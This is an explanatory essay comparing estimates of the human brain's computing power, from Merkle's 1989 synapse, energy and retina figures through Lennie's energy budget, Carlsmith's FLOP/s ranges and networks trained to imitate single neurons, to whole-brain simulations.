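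The three methods count different things, so the range between their results is not simply a margin of error around one quantity. The synapse count includes every spike that arrives at any synapse in the brain. The energy estimate is based on the greatest distance that impulses could travel with the available power, which Merkle then converted to synapse operations. The retina estimate is the number of additions an engineer would need to produce the same output, however many steps the tissue takes. All three could be correct, and better measurements would not necessarily bring them closer together.

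Merkle suggested that the retina estimate is low because an analog addition is a more powerful operation than a synaptic one, so a brain would perform fewer of them. That may be part of the reason, but a synapse does something very like an addition when it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. If these count as additions, the brain performs as many additions as synaptic operations. The gap between the estimates more likely reflects how much of the tissue's activity a well-designed program could skip.

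Merkle's range is near the low end of published estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Many of the higher ones are for the computing power needed to simulate a brain, rather than the number of operations the brain performs. For example, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take 10^18 FLOP/s at the level of its spiking neurons and 10^25 if the simulation included the chemistry of its cells.

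### Merkle's reply to Donaldson

On 28 June 1989, Merkle answered Donaldson's question about the significance of the estimate. He wrote that its most important implication was that hardware would outperform the human brain by a very large margin in the not-too-distant future.

Donaldson objected that the hardware would be useless without software and a way to connect its gates so that they could do what the brain does. Merkle agreed but expected people to solve both problems. Once engineers could image a brain in molecular detail, they could copy the function of each small part and connect the copies in the same pattern, even if nobody understood how the whole brain worked. But he thought it more likely that researchers would combine what they learned about the brain with what they learned from writing intelligent programs.

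Donaldson also doubted that a single measure of speed means much. A computer designed for one problem will solve it faster than an equally complex computer designed for another, so a machine can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Merkle accepted this but considered it largely irrelevant, because a machine designed for a task that the brain already performs should do it at least as well as the brain if their capacities are equal. A machine with a million times the capacity could then do the task a million times faster, or do it a million times in parallel.

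That conclusion holds only if the designers can copy whatever makes the brain good at the task, a condition Merkle mentioned in brackets. The two capacities must also be measured in the same units. If reproducing one synaptic operation takes a thousand gate operations, a machine with a million times as many gate operations as the brain has synaptic ones is only a thousand times faster. Merkle ignored this difference in the article too, when he forecast a desktop computer equal to at least a billion people.

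He also argued for a millionfold advantage by comparing delays. The basic delay in a nervous system is about a millisecond, and he expected the delay in future computers to be less than a nanosecond. A machine that copied the brain step by step with parts that fast would run over a million times faster, whether the brain performs 10^13 or 10^16 operations per second.

Merkle was not impressed by the fear that such a machine would turn against its makers. He worried more that it would do roughly what they had built it to do, and that they might be people others would not want to have that power. He told Donaldson that he wrote the article because people could think about this in advance only if they knew such machines were possible.

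## Newer measurements of synapses, firing rates, energy use and information flow

Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synaptic operations per second. Later evidence points to lower values for both, and the estimated firing rate has probably fallen further than the estimated synapse count.

### Counting synapses

A synapse is only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see one. Synapses also start to decay soon after death, which makes human tissue hard to work with. Researchers estimate the total number of synapses in a brain region by multiplying the number per cubic millimetre in their samples by the region's volume.

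Estimates of synapse density in the cortex agree well, at 6 to 8 × 10^8 per cubic millimetre. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) used 7 × 10^8 and a neocortical volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres, which give about 330 trillion synapses. This is about twice the 150 to 164 trillion from the neocortex counts described earlier. Lennie's volume is uncertain, since a study of one brain that used different methods found about twice as much neocortex.

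AI Impacts uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain, towards the lower end of Carlsmith's range of 10^14 to 10^15. Merkle's count is at the top of that range.

### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 300 times per second in short bursts, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times per second. These recordings probably overstate the average, because an electrode is more likely to pick up a cell that fires often. Carlsmith cites an estimate that over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be almost silent. The experts he interviewed tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes per second.

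Lennie estimated the average firing rate without recording from any cells. He calculated how much energy one spike uses and how much energy the cortex has available for spikes.

Each spike lets charged atoms through the membrane, and the cell then uses ATP to pump them back. Lennie took the energy used in each step from an earlier study of rodents and scaled it up, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses. He estimated that the average human neuron has 17,500 synapses, half of which release nothing when a spike arrives. Restoring the balance of charged atoms in the receiving cells takes 1.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules. Carrying the spike along 100 millimetres of axon and through the cell's dendrites takes another 9 × 10^8, and releasing and recycling the neurotransmitter takes about 2 × 10^8. The total is about 2.4 × 10^9 molecules per spike.

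According to Quanta Magazine, measuring ATP directly in a human brain is highly invasive, so researchers usually infer energy use from scans of glucose consumption or blood flow. Lennie used a glucose consumption rate of 0.40 micromoles per gram per minute. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, this gives the neocortex about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute. Switching off the ion pumps with a drug cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps must use about 1.7 × 10^21. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and glia takes 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes. This is enough for each of the 19 billion neurons to fire 0.16 times per second, or about once every six seconds.

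At that average, only one neuron in 312 could be sending a strong signal, which Lennie defined as ten spikes in a fifth of a second, and all the others would have to stay silent. An average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

Lennie also worked out how the answer changes with the assumptions:

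| Changed assumption | Average spikes per second |
|---|---|
| None (best estimate) | 0.16 |
| Synapses fail 20% of the time instead of 50% | 0.12 |
| Synapses fail 80% of the time | 0.24 |
| Half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 |
| Axons and dendrites 25% thicker | 0.26 |
| Glucose use 50% higher | 0.51 |
| Ion pumps use 40% of the energy instead of 50% | 0.02 |
| Ion pumps use 60% of the energy | 0.30 |
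| Several assumptions that favour a high rate, combined | 0.94 |

Lennie concluded that no single source of error has a large effect. That seems wrong for the ion pump figure, since changing it from 40% to 60% raises his estimate fifteenfold. The energy for spikes is the small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. His upper figure of 0.94 is more robust than his best estimate.

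### Evidence for higher rates

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses the same kind of calculation and gets 9.6 spikes per second, close to Merkle's assumption. It uses more precise measurements of the shapes of neurons and finds that each spike takes only 3.6 × 10^8 ATP molecules, less than a sixth of Lennie's figure. It also allots far more power to spikes, 3.7 watts. By the paper's value for the energy per ATP molecule, that is 5.7 × 10^19 molecules per second, as much as Lennie estimates the neocortex uses for all purposes. Combining the paper's energy per spike with the energy Lennie allots to spikes gives about one spike per second.

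Other research supports part of this revision. According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the sodium that enters a neuron during a spike is about 25% above the theoretical minimum, so older budgets overestimated the energy that spikes use. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a revised rodent figure of 1.19 × 10^8 ATP molecules for the spike itself, down from 3.84 × 10^8 in the study that Lennie used. Reducing Lennie's figure for carrying the spike by the same proportion would raise his average firing rate only from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second, because synapses use most of the energy in his estimate.

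Energy use per synapse gives a rough check on firing rates. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of brain tissue by its density of synapses, and finds that primate cortex uses 1.6 to 2.8 × 10^5 ATP molecules per synapse per second. By Lennie's estimate, a spike uses about 1.4 × 10^5 ATP molecules for each synapse it reaches. Even if the cortex used all its energy on spikes, its neurons could average only one or two spikes per second.

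AI Impacts estimated an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith gave the most weight to the energy evidence and chose 0.1 to 1, because Lennie considered even 0.94 too high. Both ranges are for the whole brain, though Lennie's calculation covers only the neocortex, which has about a quarter of the brain's neurons. An average of 10 now looks unlikely, but 2 or 3 is harder to rule out.

### The cost of a spike compared with Merkle's figure

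Merkle's figure of 5 × 10^-15 joules for each one-millimetre jump is the electrical energy stored in the membrane, and the cell uses more than that to restore it.

Merkle's stretch of axon has a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads and its voltage changes by 0.11 volts, so about 10^-13 coulombs of charge, or 620,000 sodium ions, must cross the membrane. The sodium pump moves three ions out for each ATP molecule, so it needs about 210,000 molecules. *Energetics of the brain and AI* uses a value of 10^-19 joules per ATP molecule, which means one jump takes 2 × 10^-14 joules, four times Merkle's figure. Allowing for 25% more sodium than the minimum raises this to about 2.6 × 10^-14 joules. Merkle's 10 watts would then power 4 × 10^14 jumps per second instead of 2 × 10^15.

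Most axons within the cortex are very thin, and Lennie assumed that they have no myelin. He estimated that one millimetre of axon uses about 8 × 10^-13 joules per spike, 160 times Merkle's figure. But that millimetre has about 175 synapses, whereas Merkle assumed one. The axon therefore uses about 4.6 × 10^-15 joules per synapse, close to Merkle's figure. Merkle's values for energy per millimetre and synapses per millimetre were too low by nearly the same factor, so the errors cancelled.

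Adding the energy used at the synapses and dendrites brings the total to 1.4 × 10^-14 joules per synaptic operation, close to Meier's estimate of 10^-14. At that rate, ten watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second, a third of Merkle's result.

Merkle's other assumption, that 10 watts go into useful computation, looks far too high if useful computation means spiking. At Lennie's estimated firing rate, the neocortex performs about 5 × 10^13 synaptic operations per second and uses only about 0.7 watts for them.

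### Where the brain's energy goes

Lennie's figures draw on a rodent study, Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They estimated that spikes use 47% of the energy for signalling, the effects of neurotransmitters on receiving cells 34%, the resting voltage 13%, and recycling the neurotransmitter glutamate 3%. They assumed 4 spikes per second, according to BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*. Each spike uses 3.84 × 10^8 ATP molecules, and its effects through glutamate use another 3.28 × 10^8, so at that rate a neuron uses 2.85 × 10^9 molecules per second on both.

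The later revision reversed the order, attributing about 20% to spikes and 50% to the receiving cells. A study of artificial spiking networks, *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), uses similar shares for a cortex whose neurons fire 4 times per second: 16% for spikes, 44% for synaptic transmission, and 40% for the resting voltage and general upkeep.

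Lennie's shares are very different because he included upkeep and found a much lower firing rate. In his estimate, spikes and their effects use only 13% of the cortex's energy. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and glia takes 38%, and nearly all the rest goes to work unrelated to signalling.

Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, studied energy use unrelated to signalling. They blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much oxygen the tissue used. Rebuilding two parts of the cells' internal skeleton took 25% and 22% of the oxygen, making fats took 18%, and making proteins took little. They state that only about half the brain's energy use is directly related to processing information.

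In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation, roughly the work a neuron does in combining its inputs, and 3.5 watts for communication, which includes sending spikes. They calculated that a neuron gets the most information per joule when about 2,000 of its input synapses pass on a signal, close to the number they derived from measurements.

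The energy split between computation and communication depends heavily on what counts as computation. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), estimated 0.2 watts for computation and over 20 times as much for communication. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used a narrower definition of computation, under which communication took 99.998% of the energy, or about 50,000 times as much as computation. Under that definition, one part of a neuron's computing uses close to the physical minimum energy per bit. If all of the neuron's energy is counted, it uses more than 10^8 times that minimum. Cannell's dispute with Yudkowsky about the brain's efficiency depends partly on the same choice of what to count.

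### Carlsmith's mechanistic method

To express the brain's activity in FLOP/s, Carlsmith had to decide how much arithmetic would replace each event. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduced those signals could leave out most of the cell's chemistry. He calls this the mechanistic method, and he estimates the arithmetic separately for ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and other kinds of signals.

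He began with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second. This is 10 to 1,000 times lower than Merkle's count.

The simplest model of a synaptic operation uses one FLOP to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving cell. One study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits, and others suggest less, so Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

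Carlsmith's higher figure is 100 FLOPs per synaptic operation. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had estimated that 40 are needed to reproduce how the effect of each spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith allowed for other complications, such as the random release of neurotransmitter at synapses. He thought imitating this randomness would take little computation, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him that the brain might use it in complex ways. The synaptic operations require 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s in total, at 1 to 100 FLOPs each.

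Working out when each neuron fires may add substantially to the computation needed, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. A simulation may have to update every neuron's voltage a thousand times per second, while the average synapse receives at most one spike in that time. A simple model that adds up a neuron's inputs until they reach a threshold takes about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the flow of ions through the membrane, takes about a million. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

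Both models can treat a neuron as a single point, but dendrites may do some computing before signals reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the dendrites' branching shape limits how much computation this adds. Carlsmith gave the example of a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated step that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch applies its own 10-FLOP step before the cell body does the same, the total is only 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would be only about 11 times the original.

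Carlsmith pointed out a gap in this argument. It counts operations for every input at every time step, whereas his estimate for synapses counts them only when a spike arrives. If a simulation had to update hundreds of dendritic branches at every step, the total could grow by a factor of 100 or more. He thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty in modelling when neurons fire, partly because artificial networks trained to imitate a single neuron can be very large.

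He was also unsure about learning. Many of the changes in learning happen more slowly than spikes, so a computer would not need to update them as often. He thought various models of learning would fit within the same range. The other signals include chemicals that spread through the tissue, direct electrical connections between cells, and signals from glia. He expected these to add little because they are slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to what the brain does. He therefore kept his total at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

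### Why the answer could lie outside Carlsmith's range

A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, needs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take several FLOPs. An average firing rate of 10 spikes per second would also raise the top of the range to 10^18. The precise timing of spikes may matter more than Carlsmith assumed, and learning may need more computation.

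The true computing requirement could also be lower. Many neurons may do overlapping work, so a program could model groups of neurons instead of each cell. The brain evolved from materials that grow and repair themselves, under tight limits on space and energy, and without ever being redesigned from scratch. An engineer with more freedom might find a way to do the same tasks with less computing. Carlsmith also noted that a similar method can overestimate what ordinary computers do. He found these reasons more convincing than the reasons for a higher figure, but acknowledged that showing an amount of computing is enough is easier than showing it is necessary.

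Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software. 10^15 FLOP/s was also his median estimate for the type of brain model he considered most carefully.

These probabilities are the judgement of one person, Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy. He consulted more than 30 experts but warned that they were not a representative sample and might lean towards lower figures. Many earlier estimates, including Merkle's, also multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, so their rough agreement does little to confirm the method. They range from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, mostly because they use different inputs.

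More data might not settle which details matter. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of a simple microprocessor. They could record and change anything in it, but the methods did not give a meaningful description of how it processed information.

### Traversed edges per second

Counting the signals in a brain is easier than deciding how much computing each one does, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with computers by how fast they move information internally.

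TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the score in a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The computer stores a huge random network of points joined by lines, known as edges. It starts at one point, follows the edges to that point's neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. The test involves little arithmetic and mainly measures how fast the computer can fetch data from memory and pass it between processors.

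A brain can be treated as a graph, with neurons as the points and synapses as the edges. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best supercomputer in November 2014 scored 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

This is the same calculation as Carlsmith's count of synaptic operations, with slightly different inputs, so it isn't independent evidence of how active the brain is. It adds a comparison with machines doing a similar job. The match is imperfect because each point in the test network has about 32 edges, while a neuron has several thousand. A brain may also have more short connections, which would make its network easier to follow. And the timing of a spike can carry information that following an edge does not, though one of the researchers expected this to make less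 than a twofold difference.

AI Impacts also converted the result to FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

There is little reason to think they do, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated the question. The ratio implies about 500 FLOPs per synaptic operation, five times Carlsmith's upper figure. Supercomputers do arithmetic much faster than they move data, so this test leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused. The figure of 500 reflects that imbalance, so a different computer design would give a different estimate for the same brain.

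### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people express only about 10 bits of information per second in their behaviour. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded have to memorise which of 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements they have been given, which is 65 bits of information. The fastest solvers do this in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister contrasted these rates with the roughly 10^9 bits per second that the senses collect.

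The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out much of what the brain does to control the body. A typist also has to sit upright, steady both arms and adjust the force of each finger, mostly without thinking about it. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, so two ways of pressing the same key count as the same action. It is a reasonable measure of how fast someone can make deliberate choices, but it is too low as a measure of all the information the brain sends to the muscles.

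Even a complete measure of behaviour would not show how much computing the brain does. It would measure the information in the result, while synaptic operations and FLOPs measure the work of producing it. Bremermann's limit also includes information sent within a system, so it would be wrong to divide it by the behavioural rate of 10 bits per second.

Chess shows how large the difference between computation and information output can be. Choosing one of about 30 legal moves conveys roughly five bits. If Deep Blue spent three minutes on that choice at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, it would carry out about 5 × 10^14 instructions, but someone who saw only its moves would measure less than a thirtieth of a bit per second.

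## Estimates from reproducing what neural tissue does

Merkle and Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. Researchers have since written programs that reproduce more of what the retina does, and programs that do the work of other brain tissue. Scaling up from these programs doesn't require deciding how much computing one spike or synapse does, but the estimate depends on how efficient the program is.

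Most of these programs are artificial neural networks, which consist of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Each use of a weight takes one multiplication and one addition.

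### The retina

To get his figure of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, Moravec assumed that it only detects edges and movement. Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more, such as anticipating motion, signaling that something expected has not appeared, and adapting to bright or dim light.

Newer estimates come from networks that predict when the retina's ganglion cells will fire in response to an image. These networks do better than several other models on natural images, though they don't reproduce everything the retina does. Carlsmith estimated that a network covering the roughly one million ganglion cells in an eye would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, or 10 to 100 million FLOP/s per cell. Merkle had estimated 10,000 additions per second per cell.

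Carlsmith was very unsure of this figure. The computation required depends heavily on the image size and on how a network built for a few cells would scale to a million. Neighbouring ganglion cells respond to overlapping parts of the image, so a large network could probably reuse much of the same computation for them.

The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy use. Scaling up estimates for the retina by these factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The choice of measure accounts for three of the four orders of magnitude in this range. By neuron count, the brain is a little under 1,000 times as large, which gives about 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s. This is near the top of the range that Carlsmith got by counting signals between neurons.

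These networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires, because nobody has shown that their designers' choices were necessary. Moravec's figure is at least 10,000 times lower, though it covers fewer functions. The network-based estimate could also be too low for the rest of the brain, since the retina is more specialised than most brain tissue and changes less with experience. Carlsmith treated the result as weak evidence that his own range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is too low.

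### The visual cortex

The visual cortex is the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts colour photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. The network uses about 10^9 FLOPs to classify one image. People can recognise about ten images per second, and matching that rate would take about 10^10 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of what a V100 graphics processor can perform.

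To scale this up, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the brain does the same job as the network. He put the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and the primary visual cortex, where most of the signals arrive first, at 0.3% to 3%. Only part of this tissue can be used for recognising objects. He also multiplied the network's computation by 10 to 1,000, because people still recognise images better than the network does.

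His middle case assumes that 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, performs the task, and that fully matching human performance takes 100 times the network's 10^10 FLOP/s, or 10^12 FLOP/s. Dividing 10^12 by that share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

| Case | Share of the brain's neurons | FLOP/s for human-level classification | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
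|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10^11 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^12 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 10^13 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith described his values for the two main assumptions as "very made-up". He still found the exercise informative, because getting well above 10^17 FLOP/s requires two extreme assumptions together: that recognising images occupies only 1% of the primary visual cortex, and that doing it as well as a person takes more than 1,000 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2 uses.

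The estimates also depend on how efficient the chosen network is. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOPs per image, according to Carlsmith's full report. If he had started from that network and kept his other assumptions, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher. A more efficient classifier would lower them all.

The estimate may also be too low. The classifier only labels images, while the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and people see a three-dimensional scene full of things they can use. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can fool the classifier. It also works with smaller images than the eye provides and far fewer categories than people know. Carlsmith tries to account for the classifier's weaker image recognition with a factor of 10 to 1,000, and for the visual cortex's other functions by assuming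 that only a small share of it recognises images, but neither figure is based on a measurement.

Such networks seem to have something in common with the cortex, since they are among the best available predictors of how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports a similar result for hearing in squirrel monkeys. The study used networks that others had trained to recognise speech, not to imitate neurons, and activity inside them predicted the monkeys' spikes in time steps as short as 20 milliseconds. At some recording sites, the networks accounted for essentially all the activity that any model could have explained. These results make it more reasonable to compare the networks with neural tissue, but they don't show that the two use similar amounts of computing.

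### A network that imitates one neuron

A brain region's functions are hard to list in full, but a single neuron has a definite set of inputs and one main output. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single neuron.

The researchers used a simulated neuron, because nobody can record everything that enters and leaves a living one. It was a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model divides the dendrites into many small compartments and solves thousands of equations for the flow of ions through them. The researchers sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded the cell's voltage and output spikes. They then trained networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the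 same inputs.

They first tried the method on the simple threshold model of a neuron. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) could imitate it.

The pyramidal cell was much harder to reproduce. Ordinary layered networks failed, even after the researchers searched thoroughly through deeper and wider designs. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, in which each unit combines signals from a stretch of recent time. It had seven layers with 128 channels each.

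This network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. For spikes, it scored an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

A network can score 0.99 and still predict many false spikes, because real spikes are rare. A cell that fires once per second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. If the network wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of those silent milliseconds, it produces about two false spikes for every real one.

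Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, a type of channel at synapses that lets in more current when the local voltage is already raised. The effect of a spike at one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, and it can last for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched the cell equally well.

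### From one neuron to the whole brain

Carlsmith used the seven-layer network's dimensions to calculate how much computation it requires. The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels. In the first layer, each of the 128 units combines 35 time steps from every input, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications. The six later layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. The total is about 10 million multiplications per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 10^21 FLOP/s.

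This is 10,000 times the upper end of Carlsmith's own range and 50 times the ceiling implied by Christiano's argument about the brain's ATP supply.

Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound, because they had tried only two types of network and thought a wider search would probably find a more compact one. They released their data to encourage others to look.

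Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used that data to train a much smaller model. A convolutional network has no memory, so it has to reprocess a stretch of past inputs at every step. Their model has memory units whose values fade at different rates, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. At each step, a small network updates these units using their current values and the latest inputs. About 20 units were enough, and the most useful ones faded over about 25 milliseconds, which is typical of the voltage across a cortical neuron's membrane.

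This model matched the convolutional network's accuracy on spikes with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. A second version, which added up the signals from neighbouring synapses as a branch of a dendrite might, needed 8,000. Spieler and colleagues also tried an LSTM, a standard type of network with memory that has no special connection to neurons, and it needed 266,000.

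If the 8,000-number version uses each number about once per millisecond, it performs about 10^7 operations per second. Running one copy for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 10^18 FLOP/s. The estimate falls by about three orders of magnitude for the same cell and the same required accuracy. An estimate of this kind depends on how hard people have looked for a substitute that needs less computation, and they may still find one that needs even less.

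The accuracy may also be higher than necessary. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result showing that a two-layer network is enough if only a cell's average firing rate matters. Nobody knows whether the brain needs each spike to occur in the right millisecond or only needs a roughly correct rate, and the answer could differ between regions.

Researchers can also use the model neuron that requires less computation to study whether a brain gains much from having complicated neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes experiments on networks made entirely of these neurons, in which the number of memory units per neuron varies separately from the number of neurons. If many simple neurons could replace a few complicated ones with less total computation, imitating each cell exactly would take more computation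 than is needed to match a brain.

A network trained to imitate a single neuron can also leave out some of what the neuron does. Random input may not bring out everything a cell does in a living brain. The simulated cell's synapses never changed, so the network did not have to reproduce learning. The largest omission may be in the simulation, because even a perfect copy of it would contain only the mechanisms its designers knew about and chose to include.

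### Human and rat neurons

Beniaguev and colleagues modelled a rat neuron, and human neurons could be more complicated. In July 2026, members of the same group published a study comparing the two. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) presented the comparison as a possible model for new kinds of AI. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reported that human brain cells can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals, but the study compared human cells only with rat cells.

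An earlier version of the paper by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describes the method. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells and trained a network of the same fixed size, with three layers, to imitate each one. The worse the network did, the more complex they judged the cell to be. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the public release of these networks, gives the formula for the score, which simplifies to

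complexity = ½ log10(1000 × (1 − AUC))

A cell scores 0 if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. These scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network's error was about twice as large for the human cells.

Dendritic area was the best single predictor of a cell's score and accounted for 74% of the variation. Human cells have larger dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by a smaller margin.

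This doesn't imply that the whole-brain estimate should be higher. The researchers measured how badly one network fitted each cell, not how large a network each cell needs. They chose the network's size in advance, and it reached an AUC above 0.99 for every human cell, as good as the seven-layer network's score for the original rat cell. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the newer simulations leave out the voltage-sensitive channels along the dendrites and hold the firing rate at one spike per second. But they provide no evidence that a human neuron takes ten or a hundred times as much computing as a rat's.

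A cell that is harder to imitate also isn't necessarily doing more useful work. A network has to reproduce every quirk of the cell's response to score well, including any that make no difference to the rest of the brain.

### Simulating whole circuits

The most literal way to reproduce neural tissue is to simulate all its cells and connections. The computing power required depends mainly on the level of detail. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software, Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels. They estimated 10^22 FLOP/s for simulating the electrical activity within each neuron's branches and 10^43 for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules, in addition to the 10^18 for spiking neurons and 10^25 for cell chemistry mentioned earlier.

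That last figure is hundreds of times higher than Lloyd's limit for a brain's mass of ordinary matter, which is about 10^40 operations per second, so it can't be the number of operations a brain performs. Simulating any object in enough detail, even a pocket calculator, takes more computing than the object itself could do.

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop, where participants in an informal poll favoured a level of detail between spiking neurons and cell chemistry. Carlsmith warns that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended. Merkle was one of the participants.

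An ordinary desktop computer can run a very coarse model of the whole brain, in which each equation stands for hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons (Davison and Appukuttan 2022, *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*). Such models help researchers study how activity in different regions is coordinated, but they contain no individual neurons or synapses.

Simulations with one simple unit per neuron had reached the size of a human brain by 2005, when Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network of 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. The simulation took 50 days on 27 processors, about four million times slower than real time. Storing the strengths of the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, more than he had, so his program recomputed the network's wiring at every time step. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation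 of up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. That is about 560 synapses per neuron, whereas a real cortical neuron has thousands.

More detailed simulations are still far smaller. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese colleagues announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron had many compartments, like the cell that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated. One second of activity took about half a minute to compute.

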